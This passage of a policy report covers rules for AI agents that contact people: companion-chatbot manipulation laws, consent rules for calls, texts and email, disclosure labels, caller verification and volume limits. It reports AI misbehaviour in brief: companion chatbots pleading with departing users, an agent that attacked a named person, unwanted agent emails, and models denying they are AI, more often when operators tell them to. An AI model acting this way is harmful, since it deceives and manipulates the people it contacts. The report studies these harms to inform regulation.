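Hinting at something left to say was the tactic that worked best in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. Neither law clearly names it, since such a hint doesn't express loneliness or try to arouse guilt. Washington's general wording might still cover it, because the techniques listed there are only examples, but a company could dispute that.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes California's 2025 law as the most limited of the three and focused on disclosure. The law requires that known minors get a reminder every three hours to take a break, but Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that it lacks those two states' stronger bans on manipulative engagement.

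New York's first AI companion law, in force since November 2025, covers a system only if it asks unprompted emotional questions, remembers past interactions and sustains a personal dialogue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). A company might escape the law by removing the unprompted questions, even if its chatbot still pleads with users who try to leave.

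Both states added protections for children in autumn 2026. California's new laws include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). A session limit controls how long a chat lasts, not who starts it. In October, New York went further than its 2025 law by banning certain chatbot behaviour with children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

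Washington's rule could provide some of the missing evidence on first messages. If companion apps stop prompting minors there in January 2027, researchers could compare how often minors return to the apps in Washington and in states without such a rule. They would need usage data from the companies and a separate measure of the minors' well-being.

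## Deciding when consent must come before contact

People who install a companion app agree to at least some messages from it, but strangers usually haven't agreed to any. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether a sender needs permission before contacting strangers. An opt-in rule forbids contact until the recipient agrees, while an opt-out rule allows contact until the recipient objects. Most countries use both, depending on the channel. The choice matters more for AI agents than for human callers, because an agent can contact thousands of strangers before the first one objects.

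### American rules for calls, texts and email

The strictest US consent rule covers calls that use artificial voices. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids calls to mobile phones in an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed beforehand, with exceptions for emergencies and a few purposes that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chooses. Congress wrote the law for recordings, but in February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices also count as "artificial". The ruling came weeks after thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Joe Biden. It also covers voices that don't imitate anyone, so a roofing firm whose agent calls mobile phones in a generic synthetic voice needs consent too.

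The FCC requires written consent for sales calls in an artificial voice but accepts oral consent for other purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). A recipient who has not consented can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law, which is far more than an AI call costs. The firm in the earlier worked example expected to gain 1 cent from each message after costs. If its messages were unlawful calls with the same costs and sales, a 1 in 50,000 chance per call of paying $500 would cancel that gain.

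Live sales calls fall under an opt-out rule. Since 2003, Americans have been able to add their numbers to the National Do Not Call Registry, and one entry covers all sellers. A company may not make sales calls to a listed number unless the person is already a customer or has agreed in writing. The registry does not apply to political calls, charity appeals or surveys. A person can sue only after receiving more than one unlawful call from the same company within 12 months, so the registry protects people poorly when many companies each call once.

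Commercial email also has an opt-out rule. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a company email any stranger if it identifies itself honestly, gives a postal address, and stops within ten business days of being asked. Recipients cannot sue under the act. Congress asked the FTC to consider a Do Not Email registry, but in 2004 the agency advised against it, partly because spammers could use the registry as a list of working addresses.

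### Europe and Canada

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires consent before a company sends marketing to individuals by automated call, email or text. A company may email or text its own customers about similar products without this consent if they can easily refuse. Member states choose between opt-in and opt-out for live sales calls and set the rules for messages to businesses.

The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU. British companies need consent for automated marketing calls that play anything other than live speech, which almost certainly includes an AI voice. Marketing emails and texts to individuals need consent too, but emails to people at limited companies generally do not. The UK regulator also treats messages that promote a political party as marketing.

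Canada's anti-spam law, in force since July 2014, requires consent for commercial emails and texts, with fines of up to C$10 million for companies. Separate telephone rules require consent for sales calls that use a recorded or synthesised voice. As an exception, the anti-spam law lets a sender assume consent if someone has published a work address without refusing unsolicited messages and the message is relevant to that person's job. For example, if an illustrator in Toronto lists her work address on her website, an agent may write to her about bookkeeping software for illustrators, but not about a beach holiday. When Canada introduced the law, a person had to find such addresses and work out what was relevant to each recipient. An agent can do both for thousands of people in an afternoon, so senders can now use the exception for far more email.

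### Three cases under these rules

The table shows which kind of rule applies when a company wants to sell something to a person who has no previous connection with it.

| Contact | United States | EU and UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI voice call to a mobile phone | Opt-in | Opt-in | Opt-in |
| Text that a person sends by hand, with an AI answering replies | Opt-out, through the Do Not Call registry | Opt-in for individuals | Opt-in, with exceptions |
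| Email that an agent writes and sends | Opt-out | Opt-in for individuals, varies for business addresses | Opt-in, except for relevant messages to published work addresses |

The rules differ for political campaigns. In the United States, a campaign still needs consent for an AI voice call but not for a hand-sent text, and neither the Do Not Call registry nor the email law applies. In the UK, the campaign generally needs consent in all three cases. Canada's anti-spam law does not cover non-commercial political messages, and it exempts requests for donations to parties and candidates.

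These rules depend on the channel, the voice, the equipment and the purpose of the contact, not on whether a person or an agent decided to make it. An agent that emails strangers on its own initiative therefore faces the same rules as a sales team, and its operator cannot count on avoiding liability by saying that nobody chose the recipients. But an agent that sells nothing may fall outside the rules altogether. AI Village's thank-you emails to programmers would probably have been legal under every marketing law described here, although several recipients plainly did not want them.

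### The gap for hand-sent texts

The TCPA's consent rule covers texts only if the sender uses an autodialer. The law defines this as equipment that stores or produces phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator and dials them. Political texting platforms instead load a list of voters and a prepared message, and a person presses "send" for each text. The industry calls this peer-to-peer texting.

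In 2018 an industry group asked the FCC to confirm that these texts needed no consent under the autodialer rule. It argued that each message goes individually from one sender to one recipient (Mintz, *TCPA Regulatory Update*, 2018). The FCC largely agreed in June 2020 (Raney, *FCC Decision On P2P Texting Analysis*). The National Consumer Law Center led consumer groups in challenging the ruling. It argued that the FCC had ignored how much the texting platforms automate, including their replies to people who write "stop". It also pointed out that the phone industry considered the texts automated enough to require recipients' consent before carrying them in bulk.

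The Supreme Court widened the gap in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) by holding that equipment is an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. A platform that texts people from a voter file may fall outside that definition even if nobody presses "send". If so, this part of federal law would not require an AI system to get consent before it texts a voter who ignored the first message. Campaigns may still keep a person in the process because of state laws, carriers' rules or fear of lawsuits.

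The FCC dismissed the consumer groups' challenge in May 2026, and TCPAWorld's *FCC DISMISSES 11 TCPA-related PETITIONS* (2026) notes that the *Facebook* decision had largely overtaken it. Days later, on 21 May, Joe Shields raised the issue again. According to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), Shields wants the agency to declare that a texting system is an autodialer if it uses a "perfunctory human being" only to click a button, sending thousands of texts an hour.

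Shields is right that the click does little to limit volume. If someone earning $20 an hour sends 2,000 texts an hour, the click adds 1 cent to each text. The 1.1 million texts in Wisconsin would have taken 550 hours of clicking and cost $11,000, and the recipients would have noticed no difference. However, a ruling in Shields' favour might achieve little, because it would not change the Supreme Court's definition and courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the law.

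European law avoids the problem by applying its consent rule to marketing texts however they are sent. Congress could do the same, but the FCC probably can't do it alone.

### Court decisions that weaken the FCC's rules

The FCC's powers over consent have shrunk since the start of 2025. That January, a federal appeals court struck down an FCC rule that would have required people to consent separately to each seller. In June, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin v. McKesson* that trial courts hearing TCPA lawsuits are not bound by the FCC's interpretation of the law. According to Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"*, both sides in such lawsuits had long treated the agency's interpretations as practically final.

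Two appeals courts disagreed with the FCC the following year. In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control*, decided in February 2026, a man had given a pest-control company his mobile number when he signed up for a service plan. The company later sent him recorded reminders to book renewal inspections, and he booked four. He then sued because he had not given the written consent the FCC requires. The court ruled for the company, holding that consent to sales calls in an artificial voice can be oral or written. The decision applies in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Prior Express Written Consent*, 2026).

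Under the reading in Olshan's *Giving Your Phone Number Can Now Count as "Express Consent"*, an AI caller in those states may now be able to phone anyone who once gave the company a number. But the reminders in *Bradford* were about a service the customer already had, so it is less clear whether a gym could have an agent call the number on an old membership form to sell protein powder.

In July 2026, another appeals court held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that a text is not a "telephone call" under the part of the TCPA that lets people sue over Do Not Call violations. The plaintiff had sought up to $1,500 per text, according to National Law Review. The decision covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and Holland & Knight (2026) note that it leaves the autodialer rule and state texting laws in place. A Ninth Circuit decision in January 2026 had treated a text as a call, but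 that decision interpreted a different part of the TCPA, according to National Law Review.

Together, *Facebook* and *Steidinger* leave recipients in those three states with little power of their own to enforce federal protections against sales texts. A platform that works from a list may not count as an autodialer, and recipients on the Do Not Call registry cannot sue over a text. Regulators can still act, but they collect few fines.

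The consent rule for AI voice calls is more secure. A court could also reject the FCC's interpretation in its 2024 ruling, but Congress wrote the words "artificial or prerecorded voice", and a synthetic voice fits them easily. The decisions so far have changed what counts as consent to such a call but have not removed the need for it.

### What consent covers and how it ends

A person who agrees to automated calls from a clinic probably expects appointment reminders, but the same agreement might cover an AI system that holds a ten-minute conversation about a new treatment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that AI calls differ in risk and that interactive ones should require separate, explicit consent. The FCC's proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would have required callers to tell people about AI-generated calls when asking for consent. The American Association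 of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2024) objected that the proposal was too broad and would be expensive for campaigns. EPIC has the better argument when the call is meant to persuade, because someone who agreed to hear a recording has not agreed to a conversation with software that adapts to their answers.

New rules also make consent harder to withdraw in some cases. Until November 2026, a caller had to honour any reasonable request to stop. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that from 25 November a caller may name one method that people must use, such as a website, a keypress or a reply of "stop". The caller must disclose the method clearly and can ignore requests made any other way. Someone who stops one type of informational message, such as payment reminders, may still receive other types.

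The FCC gives sensible reasons for the change in its draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). A customer who stopped payment reminders could also lose fraud alerts, and companies often had to process unusual requests by hand. Consumer groups supported much of the change. But the difficulty of processing unusual requests hardly applies to an AI caller, which has to understand ordinary speech to hold a conversation. If a recipient tells the agent "please don't ring me again", the agent can record that as easily as it records a sale. A company whose system understands the request should not be able to ignore it just because the recipient didn't visit a website.

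### The Club for Growth petition

On 31 August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let any political caller use an artificial voice, including an AI-generated one, for non-commercial political calls to mobile phones without consent. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the petition proposes the conditions that already apply to non-commercial recorded calls to home landlines. Each caller could call a number at most three times in 30 days, and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list.

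The group argues that the consent rule suppresses political speech, and that AI calls would help it reach voters in more languages. It also points out that the FCC already exempts some calls about package deliveries and bank accounts, which the group considers less important than political speech. AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) adds the arguments that the change would make the rules for mobiles and landlines more alike and could improve polls by reaching more voters.

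Opponents expect voters to receive too many calls. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, argues that a limit on each caller would do little to limit the total, because so many campaigns, committees and non-profits could call. If 40 groups each made their three permitted calls, a voter would receive 120 calls in a month, or four a day. Callers would also have ten days to honour a request to stop, which is a long time near the end of a campaign. EPIC adds that a political call interrupts people as much as a sales call, and that "political calls" has no workable definition.

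Critics also fear deception. A lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that an AI caller could make false promises about a candidate. Laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, but the consent rule gives regulators a second way to penalise such calls, and a lack of consent is easier to prove than an intention to deceive. The consultant behind the imitation of Biden's voice was acquitted of criminal voter suppression but still faced fines and civil damages under federal law. Two men who sent tens of thousands of voters false warnings about voting by mail were fined $5.1 million under the TCPA.

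The evidence on persuasion gives less support to Rouzer's warning that AI conversations could push voters towards extremism. Few recipients hold long political conversations with an agent, and the effects of those conversations mostly fade. The demand on recipients' attention is a stronger objection. If one group calls 10 million mobiles three times each and every call takes ten seconds of somebody's attention, recipients lose about 83,000 hours, worth $2.1 million at the $25 an hour used earlier. If the calls play a recording in a national election, the best available estimate of their effect on turnout is zero. A conversational agent might raise turnout more, but no field experiment has shown by how much.

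The comparison with package deliveries is also weaker than it looks. Someone who receives a delivery call has ordered something and usually wants to know when it will arrive. Most recipients would agree to such a call if the company asked, while few would agree to a fourth political call in one day. The exemption reflects that difference and does not imply that parcels matter more than elections.

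On 4 September the FCC asked for public comments, with replies due by 19 October. One of its three commissioners, the Democrat Anna Gomez, publicly opposed the petition. The FCC could have ruled before the midterm elections on 3 November, but by early December there was no report of a ruling on this petition or on Shields'. An exemption could still affect later elections.

### How well consent rules have worked

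The Do Not Call registry quickly reduced sales calls. The *Economic Report of the President* for 2009 cites a survey from the registry's first year, in which people who had signed up said their calls had fallen from an average of 30 a month to 6. The survey relied on people's memories and had no comparison group, but a fall of 80% is too large to dismiss.

Later figures are less encouraging. Cheap internet calling let fraudsters phone Americans from anywhere, and they had no reason to consult the registry. Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or about 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is about 50 billion a year, close to the totals the call-blocking company YouMail estimated for 2021 and 2024. The count includes calls that people want, such as school closure notices and prescription reminders, so it does not measure illegal calls alone.

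Robocall complaints to the FTC fell by about two thirds, from 3.4 million in the 2021 fiscal year to 1.1 million in 2024, while the estimated number of calls barely changed. More of the calls may have been lawful, phones may have blocked more of the bad ones before they rang, or people may have stopped bothering to complain. Complaints alone are therefore not a reliable measure of whether a consent rule is working.

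Canada's law offers a similar lesson about email. In 2015, the email security company Cloudmark reported that Canadians were receiving 29% less email than before the law took effect, and that spam sent from Canada had fallen by 37%. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes could explain part of the fall. The drop in all email probably includes many lawful newsletters that companies stopped sending because they couldn't prove consent. The drop saved recipients time, but some will have lost messages they liked.

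Consent rules mainly change the behaviour of senders who can be found and have something to lose. A national retailer has a known address and enough money to make a lawsuit worthwhile, while a fraud gang that phones from abroad under a false number faces almost no chance of paying $500 a call. Even when the FCC identifies an illegal caller, it cannot go to court itself to collect the fine. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency referred nine cases to the Justice Department between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued collection in two. In 2023, the government collected none of the penalties it had imposed that year.

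An opt-in rule can help against fraud indirectly, even if scammers ignore it. Suppose people receive 1,000 unexpected AI voice calls, of which 100 are scams and 900 come from ordinary firms and campaigns. If the rule stops all but 20 of the lawful calls, the share of scams among the remaining calls rises from 10% to 83%. People can then safely hang up on any unexpected AI voice, and phone companies can block such calls with fewer mistakes. Allowing unsolicited political calls would undo part of this benefit, because a scammer could pose as a campaign asking for a donation.

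### The free-speech objection

The strongest objection to an opt-in rule for political contact rests on American free-speech law. It has four premises:

1. Political speech has strong protection even when it reaches people who did not ask for it.
2. A campaign that must get consent before contacting strangers cannot reach most of them.
3. Recipients can protect themselves by refusing further contact.
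4. The government should not restrict political speech more than it needs to.

If all four are true, the government should use an opt-out rule for political messages, including those from AI agents.

The Supreme Court has firmly protected uninvited speech. In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), it struck down a town's ban on knocking on doors to hand out leaflets, after the town fined a Jehovah's Witness. In *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), it struck down a permit requirement for going door to door to promote a cause. In both cases the Court left the choice to householders, who could turn visitors away or put up a sign.

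An AI agent's messages probably receive some of this protection as the speech of its operator. That is harder to argue when the operator set only a broad goal and never saw the message, as with the attack on Scott Shambaugh. Canvassers also have time to visit only a limited number of homes, and the Court did not have to consider AI agents that can call people across the country at once.

An opt-in rule for AI voices stops a campaign from using them to call strangers without consent, but the campaign can still send letters, knock on doors and have people make calls. A person can also phone a voter, ask permission and then hand the call to an AI system. In *Van Bergen v. Minnesota* (1995), a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by a candidate for governor to a similar state law, which allowed recorded calls if the recipient had already agreed or a live operator first obtained consent.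 Letters, visits and calls that involve a person cost more than a call made by AI alone, but the extra cost makes a campaign choose whom to contact. The objection that consent rules keep campaigns from reaching strangers would be much stronger against a law that required consent for every political letter, text, email and visit.

The householder's right to refuse comes from *Rowan v. Post Office* (1970). The Court upheld a law that let people order a company to stop sending them advertisements they considered sexually provocative, reasoning that nobody has a right to force even good ideas on an unwilling recipient. The case supports opt-out rules, but it concerned one sender at a time. Opt-out rules protect people only if one refusal can cover many senders. Otherwise, a voter who gets one text from each of 400 groups has to refuse 400 times, and new groups can appear faster than she can answer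 them.

The argument against opt-in rules is weakest here because it assumes that refusing contact is easy. A shared register for political messages would make it easy, since voters could refuse automated political contact once, and campaigns could still write to everyone else. An appeals court upheld the Do Not Call registry in *Mainstream Marketing v. FTC* (2004), partly because each person chooses whether to join. That decision concerned sales calls, so a political register would face a stricter legal test, but it would resemble the signs turning visitors away at the door that the Supreme Court approved in earlier cases.

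The most relevant Supreme Court decision is *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). In 2015 Congress had allowed robocalls to mobiles without consent to collect debts owed to the government. The consultants, who wanted to make political robocalls, argued that this exception favoured some speech over other speech and that the whole ban should be struck down. Six justices agreed that the exception was unconstitutional. But seven voted to remove only the exception, so the ban stayed in force and the consultants still needed consent.

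*Barr* gives the Club for Growth a reasonable argument that the FCC favours some subjects, because the agency's exemptions for deliveries and bank alerts also depend on what a call is about. But in *Barr* the Court ended the special treatment rather than extending it to politics. An exemption for political calls would also depend on their content, and companies could complain that the FCC was favouring campaigns.

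The free-speech objection is therefore a reason to be cautious about requiring opt-in for political email and individual texts, which interrupt people less and for which a shared refusal list could work. It is too weak to justify ending the consent rule for AI voice calls to mobiles, because these calls interrupt people immediately, cost almost nothing to repeat, and are only one of many ways campaigns can reach the same voters.

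### Whether consent rules favour well-known names

Requiring consent before contact can help candidates and companies that people already know. Suppose a senator has 60,000 supporters who agreed to automated calls during earlier campaigns, and a first-time challenger has 2,000. Under an opt-in rule, the senator can have an AI agent call 30 times as many people as the challenger can. Under an opt-out rule, both can call anyone in the state who hasn't opted out, and AI would let the challenger do so cheaply.

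Businesses face the same problem. The European exception for existing customers lets an established shop email everyone who has bought from it, while a new rival with a better product has to find another way to introduce itself. The *Bradford* decision gives a similar advantage to American companies that already hold many phone numbers.

This is a real drawback, but an opt-out rule would not remove the advantage of being known. The senator could also use AI to call the whole state, and would have more money for lists and follow-up calls. As messages multiply, people are likely to pay attention to names they recognise and ignore the rest, as the writer in the earlier example did when he or she stopped opening email from strangers. A newcomer therefore loses much of the benefit of open access once everyone uses it.

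Lawmakers can also help newcomers without letting every sender contact everyone. In British parliamentary elections, each candidate may send one free mailing to voters in the constituency. An unknown candidate gets the same introduction as a famous one, and each voter receives at most one free mailing per candidate. A similar allowance of one text per candidate would let challengers ask voters for consent, and an agent could then continue the conversation with anyone who said yes.

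## Choosing rules on disclosure, sender identity, volume and human approval

A consent rule determines whether a sender may contact someone. Four other rules govern how: disclosing that an AI system is writing, showing who runs it, restricting the number of messages, and having a person approve them. These rules address different harms but depend on each other. For example, a cap of 100 messages a day per sender does little to restrain an operator who can pose as fifty senders.

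### What disclosure laws require

Disclosure rules address deception. Someone who thinks a person wrote to her may give time, sympathy or private details that she would not give to software.

The EU has the broadest rule. Article 50 of its AI Act requires chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026).

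Javaid reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota must disclose in the first message if the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. The laws look narrower. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote. Lawmakers wrote it for websites and apps, so it may not cover text messages.

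North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) took effect on 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Mandating disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence in political communications*. The law covers communication for a political purpose, including support for a candidate, but its wording applies to AI content made to "visually or audibly impersonate a human". That clearly includes a cloned voice, but it may not include a texting bot called Katie, because the voter neither sees nor hears a person.

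In July 2026 New Jersey was considering a rule that would make campaigns disclose when they use generative AI to give voters election information. Such a rule would be easier to apply to texts if it did not depend on impersonation.

### Labels do not weaken the argument

Several experiments have tested whether people resist an argument more when they know it comes from AI. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the same chatbot introduced itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.033, so the true difference is probably no more than about 0.065 points in either direction. The chatbot's total effect was 0.36 points, so posing as a human probably added less than a fifth to it, and perhaps nothing. Five weeks later, the difference was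 0.018 points.

Written messages give the same result. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

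Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label modelled on the EU's rule. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each chatted with a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points.

Almost 98% of participants who saw the label remembered it, but it gave them little new information. Even without a label, 98–99% of participants said afterwards that they had been talking to a chatbot. The experiment is therefore a weak guide to calls or texts in which people mistake the agent for a person. The comparison by Chen and colleagues is closer to that case, provided participants believed the chatbot that called itself human.

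### Disclosing the purpose works better

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a named position, persuade with facts and evidence, and hide that it was trying to persuade. The chatbot moved this group by 6.3 points, about half as much as the others.

The group also argued back more and rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable. An operator therefore has good reason not to disclose its purpose voluntarily, so a rule would have to require disclosure.

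It is unclear how much an ordinary statement of purpose would achieve. Participants learned the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal together, and the concealment may have put them off most. A campaign that writes "I'm an AI system and I'd like to persuade you to vote for Taylor" has no concealment to reveal. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label and a warning had little effect. A purpose disclosure also depends on what the operator reports, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

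### Labels may stop conversations from starting

Unlike the recruited participants in these experiments, strangers can hang up, and two field experiments on phone calls suggest that many do when they learn the caller is a bot.

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Bots that did not identify themselves as bots sold as much as proficient workers. When the bot identified itself before the conversation, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7% and calls became much shorter. Customers saw the disclosed bot as less knowledgeable and empathetic, although its abilities had not changed.

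The fall was much smaller when a freight platform's voice bot called 11,000 truck drivers about jobs. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan found that disclosure at the start lowered the probability of a response by about 11%. Adding "ums" and interjections to the bot's speech raised responses by over 5.6%, and it improved results even when the bot disclosed its identity. An operator can therefore obey a disclosure rule and recover some of the lost responses by making the bot sound more human.

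The two falls are not directly comparable, because one is in purchases and the other in responses. The drivers also had a reason to take calls from a platform that offered them work. Luo and colleagues found a smaller fall among customers with experience of AI, so a forecast of an 80% fall is probably too high now that so many people use AI.

Disclosure may affect how many people respond more than it affects how persuasive the conversation is. Suppose 1% of voters would talk to an unlabelled agent and each conversation raises support by 5 points. The effect is then 0.05 points per person contacted. If a label puts off 11% of those who would have talked, the effect drops to about 0.045 points. If it puts off 80%, the effect drops to 0.01 points, even though each conversation is as persuasive as before. A campaign could measure this cheaply by randomising which opening texts carry the label.

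### Disclosure on request is too weak

A rule that instead required an agent to identify itself only when asked would protect few people. In *RealityTest* (2026), UK government researchers gave about 750 people in 49 countries situations in which they might be talking to an AI, and asked what they would say to find out. Only 31% of the responses included a direct question. Others tested the partner with personal questions or requests for a video call, and many did not probe at all.

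When asked directly, 17 text models admitted to being AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and six speech models did so between 10% and 57% of the time. A single operator instruction to suppress disclosure pushed the rate below 30% even for the best models. If 31% of recipients ask and the agent admits to being AI 30% of the time, only about 9% of recipients find out. The opening message should therefore disclose that the sender is an AI, in fixed text that the model cannot alter.

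### What a label can do for autonomy

A label saying that a message comes from an AI can be worth requiring even if it does not make anyone harder to persuade. A woman who knows that software is texting her can decide not to spend her lunch break on the conversation, or not to mention her son's illness. She can also stop replying without worrying about being rude. If she continues and an argument convinces her, she has at least chosen to hear it from software.

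A disclosure label needs to identify the operator as well as the AI. A voter in Ohio told Javaid that even if an AI gives her good information, "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that". An opening such as "I'm an AI assistant for the Taylor campaign, which wants your vote" takes a few seconds to read and tells her most of what she needs to decide whether to answer.

Fraudsters will lie about whether a message comes from an AI, who sent it, how many were sent and whether a human approved it. A disclosure rule might even help them if people come to assume that unlabelled messages are from humans. Labels therefore need to be backed by some proof of the sender's identity.

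### Verifying who is calling

Rules on sender identity address fraud, impersonation and repeated contact from changing accounts. American phone companies already authenticate calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature and states how confident it is that the caller may use the displayed number. The company that delivers the call checks the signature.

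The signature covers only the number, so a scammer who rents a real number can get a valid signature for it. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) reports that authentication and related measures have reduced some faking of caller ID but have not stopped scam calls, particularly those from overseas or through resold numbers.

Authentication also depends on the company that signs the call. Lingo Telecom carried the calls imitating Joe Biden in New Hampshire and wrongly vouched for the faked numbers. In a 2024 settlement, it agreed to collect proof of its customers' legal names, addresses and lines of business.

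The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a proposal adopted on 30 April, would extend such vetting to the whole industry. It is partly based on banks' checks against money laundering. Phone companies would have to collect a name, physical address, government identification number and second phone number from each new or renewing customer. High-volume customers would also have to state their purpose, such as marketing or a political campaign. The FCC would penalize careless providers for each call they let through.

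For AI callers, the stated purpose may be the most useful part of the registration. If a customer registers as a school notification service and its agent starts selling solar panels, the phone company can cut it off without proving fraud.

In July 2026, 50 state and territory attorneys general asked the FCC for stronger know-your-customer (KYC) rules. They want providers to examine a customer's business practices and reputation as well as its identity, and they oppose lighter rules for small providers because scammers would move to them (National Association of Attorneys General, *50 state and territory attorneys general urge stronger KYC rules*). In September, 49 attorneys general asked for phone companies that pass calls to one another to do similar vetting of each other and keep records that investigators can use later (National Association of Attorneys General).

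One FCC proposal would make phone companies vet the companies that send them calls, monitor the traffic and check caller ID information. The National Law Review describes this as far more prescriptive than the current rules. In March the FCC (2026) also proposed tighter disclosure requirements for every provider that receives phone numbers, directly or indirectly. *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance* (Keith, 2026) describes a plan to score phone companies on how well they deal with illegal calls.

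No final customer-vetting rule had been reported by early December, but on 19 November the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers (Mack, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026). The decision also restricts internet-based phone providers that use equipment from companies such as Huawei and ZTE (KFBK News Radio, *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access*, 2026). The decision closes one route to phone numbers but does not address callers who rent numbers from an American reseller.

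Vetting can also harm honest people. Someone who buys a prepaid phone to escape a violent partner has good reason not to hand over her address. The FCC asks about such privacy concerns but has not resolved them. A light check for ordinary phone users and a strict one for anyone who wants to place thousands of calls would avoid most of this harm and still cover robocall campaigns, which depend on volume.

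### Tying an agent to its operator

None of these measures covers email, where anyone can open an account in minutes. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that other people can use to look up information about it.

If a museum's agent emailed a retired curator from four addresses and every email carried the same signed operator code, her email provider could block all four addresses after she refused once. If 300 agents wrote to her, she could tell from the codes whether they belonged to 300 operators or one.

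A registrar could match each code to an operator's name and release the name only to a court, much as the police can trace a car's owner from its number plate but other drivers cannot. This would protect people who have good reasons to write anonymously, and it would still have given Scott Shambaugh a way to pursue whoever ran the agent that attacked him.

But the operator of a freely downloadable model can leave the code out. Identifiers would then work only if email providers could recognise unsigned automated messages and treated them with suspicion. An agent that sends ten emails a day from a normal account looks much like a person. The scheme would be most useful to operators who are not the main problem, those who want recipients to trust their messages.

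### Limits on the number of messages

Volume limits are meant to reduce the attention that unwanted contact takes up and to prevent overuse of a channel. A cap on each sender prevents pestering but not a flood from many senders, a point Rouzer made in objecting to the Club for Growth petition. A cap can also still allow frequent contact. NewsRadio 1360 KKTX's *Oregon Joins 48 States Urging FCC For Robocall Protections* (2026) describes an Oregon measure that would count texts as telephone solicitation and limit telemarketing calls to three a day, which would still allow about 90 a month.

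A cap on the total messages a person receives from strangers would deal with this, but only the recipient's phone company or email provider can count them all. That company would also have to choose which messages to deliver. If it delivers the first five each week, senders will rush to send theirs as soon as the week begins.

Email providers instead use a limit based on recipients' reactions. Since February 2024, Google has told senders of 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users to keep the share that recipients mark as spam below 0.3%, and preferably below 0.1%. Senders who exceed this risk having their messages blocked or filtered. The limit lets a newsletter that people like reach millions, but quickly puts an unwanted one at risk of being blocked.

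A volume rule that relies on a daily threshold and spam complaints has two weaknesses. The threshold misses an operator who spreads 4,000 messages over a hundred accounts. People can report only the messages they see, so those that go straight to the spam folder attract few complaints.

Messaging apps are stricter because they control the accounts. WhatsApp, for example, has limited new business accounts to starting conversations with 250 people a day, and raised the limit for those whose messages recipients rarely block or report. An agent on such an app has to increase its volume gradually, which gives the platform time to notice a problem before it affects many people. WhatsApp also charges businesses for marketing messages.

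### Charging for each message

Charging for each message makes senders consider the time they take from recipients. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor proposed a charge in computing time, which would require the sender's computer to solve a moderately hard problem for each email. The extra work would be barely noticeable to a person but significant for a bulk sender.

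Computing has become too cheap for making a sender's computer solve a problem before each message to work well. If a rented processor costs 5 cents an hour, a ten-second problem adds about a hundredth of a cent to each message. Adding a full cent would take 12 minutes of work, and somebody emailing her sister from the same kind of processor would have to wait that long too. Criminals such as the owners of the Storm botnet would use other people's machines and pay nothing.

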